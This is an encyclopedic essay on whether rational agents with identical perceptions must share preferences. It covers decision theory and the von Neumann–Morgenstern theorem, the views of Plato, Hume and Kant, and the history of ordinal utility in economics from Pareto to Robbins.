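# Must rational agents share preferences?

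## The argument, the standard reply and the terms they use

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. It treats beliefs and wants very differently. If two people read the same thermometer in good light and come away believing different temperatures, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they agree on the temperature but one likes the cold and the other hates it, decision theorists do not ordinarily think either is mistaken. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether this difference in treatment is right, and economists and game theorists have joined them.

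The shared-preference thesis is the view that rational agents with identical perceptions of the world must have identical preferences.

1. Where an attitude answers to the world, the world as a rational agent perceives it settles what that attitude will be.
2. Preferences are among the attitudes that answer to the world.
3. So two rational agents who perceive the world identically have no room to differ in their preferences.

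An attitude "answers to the world" if the way things are can make it correct or mistaken. Belief is the standard example. The first premise needs some care even for belief, because two people with different priors (the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence) may interpret the same evidence differently. But most of the dispute concerns the second premise.

That premise is less strange than it may look. According to Steele and Stefánsson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another, and judgements can be wrong. The philosopher John Broome goes further, as Briggs reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Broome lets utilities measure how good outcomes objectively are,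 and suggests that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it. On that reading, a difference in preference starts to look like a disagreement about a matter of fact.

The standard reply is that the second premise is false. On this view, rationality means choosing well given a utility function (a numerical record of what the agent wants, defined more exactly below), and it does not determine what that function should be. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, introduce the subject with Lewis Carroll's Alice, who asks the Cat which way she ought to go and is told that it depends on where she wants to get to. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives another example in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Under the economist's model of rational choice, Peter's preference for a side serving of mouse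 droppings over one of carrots is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

### Preference, utility and credence

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of alternatives from better to worse, in that agent's view. Decision theorists usually require the ordering to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two alternatives. Transitivity means, for example, that an agent who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, must also rank tea at least as high as water.

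A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent such an ordering. Hausman imagines an agent, Jill, who lists her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row, and then numbers the rows in any way that rises towards the top. Any such numbering is an "ordinal" utility function. If Jill gives a banana a higher number than an apple, the number records that she prefers the banana. It is not an amount of utility in the banana that explains why she chooses it.

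Row numbers don't measure the distances between options. Decision theorists measure these by asking about gambles. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's scale. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the ratios between the gaps are not. A utility function of this kind is called "cardinal", and a representation theorem guarantees that one exists for any agent whose preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms.

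Each agent's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a 10 on one person's scale has no fixed relation to a 10 on another's. Two travellers might rank every option the same way, including lotteries, even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. So two people can have identical preferences, in the decision theorist's sense, without having identical feelings.

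A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a probability. Expected utility brings credence and utility together: it is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o),

and the orthodox theory tells the agent to choose an act for which this number is highest.

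### Where agreement follows and where it need not

A final preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something as a means to something else. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture. They would stop wanting the hammer if they stopped believing it would help. Wanting a headache to stop is usually a final preference, since most people with headaches just don't want to have them.

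Something close to the shared-preference thesis is true of instrumental preferences. An act's expected utility depends only on the probabilities and utilities of its possible outcomes, so two agents with the same credences about what each act would lead to and the same utilities for the outcomes will rank the acts alike. They will also rank the acts alike if their utilities differ only in the arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes every expected utility in the same way, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the ranking stays the same.

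So when two such agents disagree about means, they must differ in belief. Suppose two people each assign utility 10 to winning the lottery and then travelling the world, and utility 0 to winning without travelling. One has credence 0.9 that winning would lead to travelling, and the other has credence 0.2. Winning is then worth 9 to the first and 2 to the second, and this difference would disappear if they agreed on how likely winning is to lead to travelling. Much of what people ordinarily call a difference in preference may be of this kind. Hausman points out that a news report of an E. coli outbreak can change even a preference for strawberry ice cream, and he concludes that economists who think preferences are beyond rational criticism are mistaken.

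This dependence on belief might seem to threaten the standard reply. The utility of a proposition, on a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s, is the average of the utilities of the different ways it could come true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. The rule ties wanting to believing so closely that someone who knew an agent's utilities could calculate the agent's credences from them:

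Cr(A) = [U(A or not-A) − U(not-A)] / [U(A) − U(not-A)],

provided that the agent is not indifferent between A and not-A. If beliefs can be read off wants, it is hard to see how the two could be independent.

Schwarz answers by considering what he calls an agent's concerns, which are propositions specific enough to settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. Someone who cares only about being free from pain and being admired has four concerns: both, neither, and each without the other. For this person, the utility of "being in pain" depends on how likely they think admiration is, given pain, but the utility of "being in pain and admired" doesn't depend on any belief, because that proposition settles everything they care about. Jeffrey's rule determines the utilities of less specific propositions from the agent's credences and the utilities of the concerns, but it doesn't constrain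 the utilities of the concerns themselves. Any credence function is therefore compatible with any assignment of utilities to concerns.

That is the most exact form of the standard reply, and it is correct about the formal theory, but whether it is also correct about rationality is a separate question. Steele and Stefánsson describe decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. Schwarz himself allows that someone manipulated by an abusive partner may be choosing well by her own desires and still ought to have different ones. In the usual vocabulary, the theory supplies procedural standards for how attitudes are formed and fit together, and leaves open whether there are also substantive standards for what agents want.

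A bolder version of the reply holds that no desires are intrinsically irrational. This is the Humean view, named after David Hume, which holds that reason and belief alone neither produce final desires nor show them to be mistaken. The philosopher Donald Hubin explains that a counterexample would have to be a desire whose irrationality does not depend on any contingent fact about the person who has it, including that person's other beliefs and desires. Peter's taste for mouse droppings is not a counterexample, because the objection to it depends on his wish to be healthy.

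The bolder version has its own difficulty, though, because it needs an account of what counts as an outcome. Schwarz borrows a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A man offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but when offered only the small and the medium, he takes the small. If outcomes are just slices of cake, no utility function fits his choices. If "taking the biggest slice on offer" is part of the outcome, one fits easily, since he may be avoiding the biggest slice out of politeness. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes without limit can make any pattern of choice consistent, and then the axioms rule out nothing. Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. As Hausman notes, applying this rule takes a substantive theory of what is rational to prefer. This seems to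 be a real problem for anyone who wants rationality to be purely formal. It gives the shared-preference thesis little support, since such a theory could rule out some preferences without ruling out all but one set.

### Two people and an umbrella

Ruth and Owen are each about to go for a walk, and both put the chance of rain at 0.3. Both assign a utility of 8 to carrying an umbrella, whether or not it rains, and 10 to leaving it at home if the day is dry. They differ over getting wet, which has a utility of 0 for Ruth and 5 for Owen.

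| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth carries it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruth leaves it | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Owen carries it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Owen leaves it | 5 | 10 | 8.5 |

Ruth carries the umbrella and Owen does not, although they agree about the weather and rank the three outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: walking dry and unburdened, carrying the umbrella, and getting wet. So two people can agree on the order of outcomes and still choose different acts. Briggs makes the same point with a 0.6 chance of rain and two other utility functions that rank the outcomes the same way but lead to opposite choices.

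Ruth's and Owen's scales have no common unit, so her 0 and his 5 do not mean that she would suffer more in the rain. They disagree about where carrying the umbrella falls between getting wet and walking free and dry. Ruth puts it four fifths of the way up, and Owen three fifths. So Ruth leaves the umbrella behind only when the chance of rain is below 0.2, and Owen only when it is below 0.4. On most days they would do the same thing, and a neighbour who never saw them set out when the chance of rain was between those two figures would have no reason to think that their preferences differed.

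According to the standard reply, neither Ruth nor Owen has made a mistake. A defender of the shared-preference thesis has to find either a mistake or a hidden difference in what the two perceive. Ruth may think that wet clothes cause colds. If so, her 0 depends on that belief, and the example does not yet compare final preferences. Or wet clothes may feel worse to her than to Owen, in which case it is no longer obvious that the two perceive the same world.

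A third possibility is that two people differ in their attitude to risk, even if they agree on how bad it is to get wet. Expected utility theory leaves no room for a separate attitude to risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, counts risk-aversion among four major challenges to it. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent may rationally give the chance of the better outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose someone shares Owen's credences and utilities but squares that chance, so that 0.7 counts as 0.49. For them, leaving the umbrella is worth 5 + 0.49 × (10 − 5) = 7.45, which is less than the 8 for carrying it, so they carry it. If Buchak is right that such an agent can be rational, shared beliefs and final preferences guarantee shared instrumental preferences only among people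 who also treat risk alike.

### What "identical perceptions" and "same preferences" could mean

The weakest reading of "identical perceptions" is that two agents have the same evidence. Ruth and Owen, for example, have seen the same forecast and the same clouds. Even their credences may differ, because they may have started with different priors.

A more demanding reading is that they have the same beliefs about all the facts, including facts about each other. Both might know that Ruth is miserable in wet clothes and that Owen barely notices them. They then agree completely about the world, including the fact that they are different.

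On the most demanding reading, Owen and Ruth have the same experience, including how things feel, so a soaked collar is equally unpleasant to both. Whether anyone could have all the beliefs without the experience depends on whether knowing what a sensation is like is knowledge of a fact, which philosophers dispute.

"Same preferences" is also ambiguous. It may mean the same ranking of world states, where a world state is a complete description of how things are that favours nobody's point of view. It may instead mean the same self-locating (or *de se*) preferences, which are preferences about what happens to oneself. Two people can share one kind without sharing the other. If Ruth and Owen are splitting a cake and each thinks "the larger slice for me", they have the same self-locating preference but opposite rankings of world states. If both want Ruth to have the larger slice, they rank the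 world states alike but have different self-locating preferences, because she wants it for herself and he wants it for someone else.

Sharing preferences may also mean having the same wants conditional on one's tastes. Ruth and Owen could both hold that anyone who hates getting wet should carry an umbrella at a 0.3 chance of rain, and that anyone who hardly minds should not. If Ruth and Owen differed in how much they minded getting wet, only one of them might carry an umbrella, but each would think the other had chosen sensibly.

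Whether rational agents must share preferences may depend on which pair of these senses is used. It is a very strong claim that Ruth and Owen must rank all world states alike if they have the same evidence, and their quarrel over the cake counts against it unless one of them is being irrational. Someone who thinks there is no disputing about tastes could still accept the much weaker claim that people who agree on all the facts would agree on what suits each taste.

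## Plato, Hume and Kant on whether reason sets ends

The shared-preference thesis is much older than decision theory. In two of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues for a very similar view, that people choose badly only because they are mistaken about what is good.

### Plato on desire and measurement

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno proposes that virtue is the desire for honourable things together with the ability to get them. Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things. Meno thinks some people do, either mistaking them for good things or knowing they are bad. Socrates answers that those who mistake bad things for good really desire the good. The others would have to know that bad things harm whoever gets them and that harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. He concludes that nobody desires bad things while recognising them as bad. He says the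 desire for good "belongs to our common nature" and that no one is better than anyone else in that respect.

"Good" here means good for the person who gets it, and Meno's examples include gold, silver and public office. Two candidates for the same office can both desire the good in this sense but want opposite results. They share a self-locating preference but rank world states differently. So even if the argument is sound, it does not show that people who see the good clearly will want the same things to happen.

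The argument in Plato's *Protagoras*, also in Lamb's 1924 translation, is more elaborate. Socrates says most people think that a man can know what is best and still not do it, because pleasure overcomes him. If asked why they call some pleasures bad, he thinks, these people could only answer that such pleasures lead later to disease and poverty, which are painful. If asked why they call surgery and military service good, they could only point to later benefits such as health and wealth, which bring pleasure or relieve pain. So pleasure and the absence of pain are the only ends they can name. Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good" in their explanation, and it becomes the claim that a man does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him. He can make sense of this only as the man accepting a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good.

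Socrates thinks that a man makes this exchange because he has misjudged the sizes. Nearby pleasures and pains look larger than distant ones, as physical objects do. If our welfare depended on picking long things and avoiding short ones, it would be safer to measure them than to trust appearances, and choosing among pleasures takes the same kind of skill. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 5 units of pleasure and the next morning's headache brings 8 units of pain. Anyone who drinks must be seeing the pain as smaller than the pleasure. Plato has Socrates conclude that what most people call being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

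Socrates treats courage in the same way. Protagoras points out that brave people are willing to go to war and cowards are not, so they seem to want opposite things. Socrates replies that both go towards what they think they can face, and that cowards don't know what is really worth fearing. On this account, people choose differently only because they perceive their situation differently, and two people who measured correctly would choose alike.

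This conclusion depends on everyone wanting as much as possible of the same single good. Even then, people may disagree about particular things, since rain may cause Ruth more pain than it causes Owen. Socrates also assumes that nearness makes no difference once the sizes are known. He asks whether present and future pleasures differ in anything except their amounts of pleasure and pain, and thinks his opponents could name no other difference. But the drinker might answer that he puts the headache at its full 8 and simply cares less about tomorrow.

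Plato may not have accepted the premise about pleasure himself. Protagoras at first says some pleasant things are not good, and Socrates gives his imagined opponents a chance to name an end other than pleasure. Scholars disagree about whose view the hedonism is, and Josh Wilburn attributes it to the many and to Protagoras. If Wilburn is right, Plato shows at most that people who think pleasure is the only good should also think bad choices come from ignorance.

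### Hume's argument that passions cannot be false

David Hume did not think the drinker who cares less about tomorrow was irrational. He attacks the idea that reason and passion compete to govern the will in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). G. J. Mattey, in his notes on the section, traces that idea back at least to Book IV of Plato's *Republic*.

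1. Reason either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or works out from experience what causes what.
2. Comparing ideas does not move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt.
3. Knowing what causes what does not move anyone either, unless they already care about the cause or the effect.
4. So reason alone cannot produce an action.
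5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, so reason alone cannot oppose a passion.

Hume's other argument bears more directly on the shared-preference thesis. He thinks of a belief as a kind of copy, which is false if it fails to match what it copies. A passion, he says, copies nothing. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. Since a passion does not represent the world, it cannot misrepresent it, and so cannot be false or contrary to reason. Hume repeats the argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, and extends it to volitions and actions. If he is right, the world does not make preferences correct or incorrect, and the second premise of the argument for the shared-preference thesis is false.

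People call desires unreasonable, and Hume allows this in two senses. A passion may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who is not there. Or someone acting on a passion may choose means that will not achieve the end. Hume illustrates both with someone who wants a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but is really disagreeable, and who tries to reach it in the wrong way. He insists that the case involves no other error. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable rather than the passion.

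Misjudging the fruit seen from a distance is very close to the kind of mistake Socrates had in mind. Hume agrees that reason can correct it, and that the longing for the fruit then stops. He disagrees with Socrates about what is left once people have corrected all such mistakes. In his most famous example, it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nor would it be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledg'd" means that he has not misjudged the sizes of the two goods.

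Hume does not recommend any of these preferences. He thinks actions can deserve praise or blame without being reasonable or unreasonable. In his account, reason often seems to restrain passion because we mistake calm desires for reason. Some desires, such as the love of life, kindness to children and a general wish for what is good, are so calm that we hardly feel them. On this view, a drinker who puts down his glass to feel well in the morning has a calm desire that is stronger than his violent desire to drink.

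Neither argument is likely to persuade someone who starts from the opposite view. As Elijah Millgram points out in *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995), a believer in practical reasoning will ask why it isn't a third kind of reasoning, alongside the two on Hume's list. They will also ask why a state of mind can't both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to. Millgram thinks Hume's premises make more sense given Hume's theory of how thoughts represent things. Hume took ideas to be something like mental pictures, which represent by resemblance. Writing "belief" across a picture of a landscape only produces a picture of a different landscape, so Hume distinguishes believing something from imagining it by how vivid the picture is. But vividness runs along a single scale, from sensations through memories and beliefs down to imaginings, and desire has no obvious place on it.

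This helps explain why Hume denied that passions represent anything, but people who don't think that thoughts are pictures need another reason to agree with him. The philosopher David Lewis later tried to supply one using decision theory.

### Qualified judges and blameless differences

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume discusses the view that nobody's taste is better than anyone else's, which might seem to follow if passions cannot be mistaken. He describes it in terms close to those of the *Treatise*. On this view, sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different sentiments about the same object can all be right. He then observes that nobody believes this in extreme cases. Someone who ranked the poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as badly wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

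Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how taste can be better or worse. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Each man had detected something real that the people laughing had missed. Hume thinks many disagreements about art are like this. A good judge needs this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

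This is a real qualification of Hume's position. He says that a defective organ may produce a sentiment we can call erroneous, which is surprising because he had argued that passions cannot be false. But his example is a man with a fever, whose palate we do not trust, and his standard is what pleases people when their faculties are in good order. He expects good judges to agree because human beings are built alike, and his evidence is that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleases Paris and London. A rational creature with different organs might detect the leather in the wine and like it, and nothing in the essay implies that it would be mistaken.

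So Hume gives the shared-preference thesis some support as a rough generalisation about how people judge art, but none as a claim about rational agents. This reading keeps the essay consistent with the *Treatise*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, discussions that concentrate on this one late essay misrepresent how closely his aesthetics is tied to the rest of his philosophy.

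Hume does not expect even good judges to agree about everything. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader prefers the sublime and another raillery, and most people enjoy characters who resemble those of their own age and country. Hume calls differences of temperament "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can settle them. He is much less tolerant about morals. If an ancient poet describes cruelty without disapproval, Hume can excuse the poet but cannot share the feeling. He counts the lack of disapproval as a real fault in the poem, but he never says that the poet has reasoned badly.

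### What Kant's law would make common to everyone

Some of Hume's contemporaries believed that reason reveals moral laws that bind every rational mind. Hume replied that knowing what virtue is and conforming the will to it are different things. His opponents would have to prove that this knowledge must influence every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differed in other ways. He thought nobody could prove this, because we learn only from experience what influences what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that, in his view, rational beings without feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice.

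Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), agrees that no experience of human beings could establish a law for every rational being. But he thinks the ordinary idea of duty already includes such a law. In his view, the command not to lie, for example, applies to all rational beings and not only to humans, so its basis must lie in reason itself rather than in human nature. A follower of Hume will reply that the ordinary idea of duty may be wrong about how far duty extends. Kant leaves the argument that reason can govern the will in this way to the last part of the book.

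Kant's view of one kind of practical reasoning is close to the standard reply. A hypothetical imperative is an instruction for achieving some aim. Kant says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions, because whether the aim is rational and good is not at issue. A categorical imperative, by contrast, requires an action regardless of any further aim. Kant's central example is the rule that people should act only on maxims (the principles they act on) that they could also will as universal laws.

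Suppose there is only one umbrella, and Ruth considers telling Owen that the forecast is dry so that she can take it. Her maxim is to deceive people whenever it gets her what she wants. If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe such assurances, and her lie would not work. So she cannot consistently act on the maxim and will that everyone else do the same. Owen may not lie to her either, although he has less reason to want the umbrella. The moral law applies equally to both of them, but it does not determine how much either should mind getting wet.

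Kant distinguishes the good, which has a claim on every rational being, from the agreeable, which depends on each person's senses. He does not expect people to find the same things agreeable. Inclinations belong with the agreeable, and to a large extent happiness does too. Kant thinks that everyone wants to be happy, but that people have no settled idea of what would make them happy, and that their ideas of it come from experience.

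Kant comes nearer to a shared end when he discusses a man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents. He concedes that a world in which everyone did this could exist, but says that no one could will it, because a rational being necessarily wants to develop abilities that are useful for all kinds of possible aims. A Humean may doubt that this desire is necessary, and suspect that it depends on having some aim the abilities would serve. Kant also holds that every rational being is an end in itself, which others must never treat merely as a means. If both claims are correct, rational agents share some ends. They can still pursue very different aims, since one person can develop her talents as a surgeon and another as a violinist, and neither need use anyone merely as a means.

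Kant's claim is weaker than the shared-preference thesis, because a constraint on maxims is not a complete preference ordering. Kant is also not predicting how people behave. A perfectly good will would follow the law without being told to, but human beings often know what the law requires and want something else.

### Whether Hume accepted even instrumental norms

Kant thought that anyone who wills an end is rationally committed to willing the means. Many philosophers suppose that Hume agreed, and disagreed with Kant only about whether reason can also set ends. They usually use "Humean" for theories of practical reason on which reason governs the choice of means and desire supplies the ends. The standard reply takes the same view.

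Millgram argues that this is a misreading. Both of Hume's main arguments lead to the conclusion that reasoning never produces practical conclusions, which rules out reasoning about means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon because they expect it to taste good, and then discovers that it is unripe. People usually stop wanting the fruit at that point, as Hume says, but on Millgram's reading this is only a fact about human psychology. Someone who still wanted the fruit would not be making a mistake, and neither would someone who knew how to get a ripe one but had no desire to do so.

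Hume's text offers some support to each side. He lists choosing insufficient means among the senses in which people call a passion unreasonable, which looks like an instrumental standard. But he calls this way of speaking "figurative and improper", and says that the fault is always in the judgement. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) supports the sceptical reading, and adds that his arguments can be rebuilt from assumptions that modern instrumentalists accept. If so, instrumentalists cannot easily keep his conclusion about ends while rejecting his conclusion about means.

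Other scholars think the sceptics' idea of practical reason is too narrow. *Hume and practical reason* attributes the sceptical reading to Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard as well as Millgram, and traces it to Kantian assumptions about what practical reason has to do. On its account, Hume thinks people reason practically when they discuss and evaluate character traits and moral values with one another. *Humean Rationality* (2025) also finds normative elements in his theory that go beyond matching means to ends.

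Millgram seems right about the two passages he analyses, since Hume says plainly that the passion itself is never unreasonable. That doesn't settle what Hume thought elsewhere, and the Humean view about final desires doesn't depend on it. The standard reply is more vulnerable to his reading. Suppose that Ruth wants above all to stay dry, believes that only the umbrella will keep her dry, has no competing desire, and still feels no inclination to take it. Decision theorists would say that she is choosing badly, but if Millgram is right, Hume would say only that she is unusual. Decision theorists who rely on Hume for the claim that reason does not set ends would then need another source for the claim that it governs means.

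## How economics came to take preferences as given, 1906–1954

Many nineteenth-century economists thought that everyone had the same basic wants, so they had no need to ask whether reason sets ends. They measured the "utility" of a thing by how much it helped people gain pleasure or avoid pain. By the middle of the twentieth century, economists used "utility" to mean a number that records where an option comes in someone's ranking. With utility defined this way, two rational agents need have nothing in common except that each is consistent.

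### From pleasure to rankings

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, defines an object's utility as its tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain, for whoever's interest is in question. This gives people who disagree about what to do a common subject to discuss. If everyone instead takes their own sentiment as the standard, Bentham thinks, then once one man has said "I like this" and another "I don't like it", they have nothing more to say to each other. He meant this as an objection to judging by sentiment, but economists later accepted a very similar view as a description of disagreements about ends.

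The economist Francis Edgeworth tries to define a quantity of pleasure in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He gives utility two dimensions, intensity and time, and takes the smallest increment a person can perceive as the unit of each. If Ruth spends 3 units of time by the fire at an intensity of 4, she gets 12 units of pleasure. Comparing groups of people adds a third dimension, their number, with each person's unit counting the same as anyone else's. In his discussion of hedonimetry, the measurement of pleasure, he imagines a perfect instrument that would continuously record the height of someone's pleasure. He admits that nobody can count the units, but thinks it is enough that we can observe more pleasure in one place than in another.

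If utility is a quantity of pleasure, a claim about someone's utility is a claim about their feelings, and it can be false. Jevons's *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) explained wealth and value by indefinitely small amounts of pleasure and pain. According to Sugden's *Rational Choice* (1991), Jevons reduced all pleasures and pains to a single dimension and all desires to the desire for as much utility as possible. This explains why preferences are complete and transitive, since any two amounts of utility can be compared and the comparisons never go in a circle. Everyone in this theory has the same final preference, a self-locating one for their own pleasure, and people differ only in what pleases them. Socrates put a similar view to Protagoras, but Jevons claimed only that it was a simplification good enough for economics.

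According to *Ordinal Utility*, a chapter on the history of the subject, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto reversed the order of explanation from about 1900, treating preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical index of it. In his *Manual of Political Economy*, first published in Italian in 1906, he analyses an economy as a contest between people's tastes and the obstacles to satisfying them. He starts from indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally. If Ruth is indifferent between four loaves with one bottle of wine and two loaves with two bottles, but prefers three of each to both, the first two combinations lie on one curve and the third lies on another. An economist can number these curves as freely as Hausman's Jill numbered her rows, provided that the preferred curve gets the higher number. Pareto remarked that the individual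 could disappear, provided he left a photograph of his tastes.

Other economists reached a similar view separately. *Ordinal Utility* recounts that in a debate in Austria between 1907 and 1912, Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises rejected Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that utility has a unit. But treating utility as only a record of preferences required showing which preferences it can record, and Pareto had not fully done this. In a 1906 review, the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that Pareto had simply assumed that an index exists when there are three or more goods, and Pareto conceded that the point was reasonable.

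### Robbins on given ends

The English economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, made neutrality about tastes part of the definition of economics. He defined the subject as the study of how people use scarce means with alternative uses to pursue their ends. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says this is still the most widely used definition of economics, and notes that Robbins's footnote to it cites Mises and several others, including the Austrian economist Carl Menger.

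Robbins illustrates the idea with a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. Rents fall for vineyards and rise for quarries that supply stone for churches. The economist explains the new prices in the same way as the old ones, since only the demands have changed. Robbins leaves the question of why people value one thing above another to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists. He thinks economists could remove the theory of pleasure from Jevons's work without damaging the rest. He also denies that science can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which removes Edgeworth's third dimension. He says that being told he had the same capacity for satisfaction as his neighbour filled him with "unutterable fury", although he was willing to assume it for convenience.

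So far this is a division of labour, and someone who believed that reason sets ends could accept it. But Robbins also makes the stronger claim that no science can settle a disagreement about ends. He imagines a committee consisting of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether lending at interest is wrong, but they should be able to agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". When people disagree about ends, he says, they must either fight or tolerate each other, depending on how much the matter means to them and how strong their opponents are.

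Robbins argues that claims about what ought to be differ in kind from claims about what is. We can find out how much pork people would buy at various prices by asking them or by watching the market, but we cannot conceive of checking in the same way whether it is wrong to value pork. If this is right, observation does not settle which ends people ought to have. Kant would have agreed, but he thought that reason establishes a moral law without help from experience, and Robbins offers no argument against that. Robbins leaves the matter to moral and political philosophy, which he calls a more disputable area.

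For Robbins, rationality requires only that people choose with full awareness of the alternatives they are giving up. Citizens who put a tariff on wheat to secure their food supply in wartime are not irrational if they know that it will make them poorer. Economists can also tell people when two of their aims cannot both be achieved. He admits that this makes economics worth having only if it is good to choose with knowledge, which is itself a judgement about ends, and he thinks there can be no argument with people who reject it. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) holds that his principles survive in most textbooks but that analysing means while ignoring ends is less neutral than it appears.

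### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

According to Sugden, economists from the 1930s on were embarrassed by the old psychology of pleasure and looked for a foundation in rationality alone. Three works supplied most of that foundation. Frank Ramsey, in a paper published in 1931, showed how to define a person's credences from their preferences over gambles. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived expected utility from axioms about preferences over lotteries. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence from preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities.

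The argument about shared preferences is easiest to follow with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Let L, M and N be any lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes. Write L ≽ M if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and L ~ M if the agent is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M is a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. The axioms are:

1. **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
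2. **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. **Continuity.** If L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one between them: for some p from 0 to 1, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
4. **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their order: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

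Independence means, for example, that if Ruth prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(oᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome oᵢ. The agent need not calculate anything or have any feeling that u measures. The agent only has to choose as if maximising the average of u.

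To construct u, give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Every other outcome gets its number from a matching gamble between those two, as Bangkok did for the traveller, and continuity guarantees that there is such a gamble. By independence, the agent will not mind if each prize in a lottery is exchanged for its matching gamble. Every lottery then comes down to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and this chance is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery makes it larger. (An agent who is indifferent between all the outcomes gives them all the same number.)

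The function u is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Another function v represents the same preferences if and only if v(o) = a·u(o) + b for every outcome o, with a > 0.

### Why the axioms permit every ranking

The theorem also works in the other direction. Take n outcomes, assign any numbers whatever to them, and rank lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. The ranking is complete and transitive because real numbers can always be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. It is continuous because, when L is worth more than N, the mixture with

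p = [EU(M) − EU(N)] / [EU(L) − EU(N)]

is worth exactly as much as M. (If L and N are worth the same, so is M, and any p will do.) It satisfies independence because the expected value of pL + (1 − p)N is p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N). When L and M are each mixed with N, the second term is the same for both, so it cannot change which is larger.

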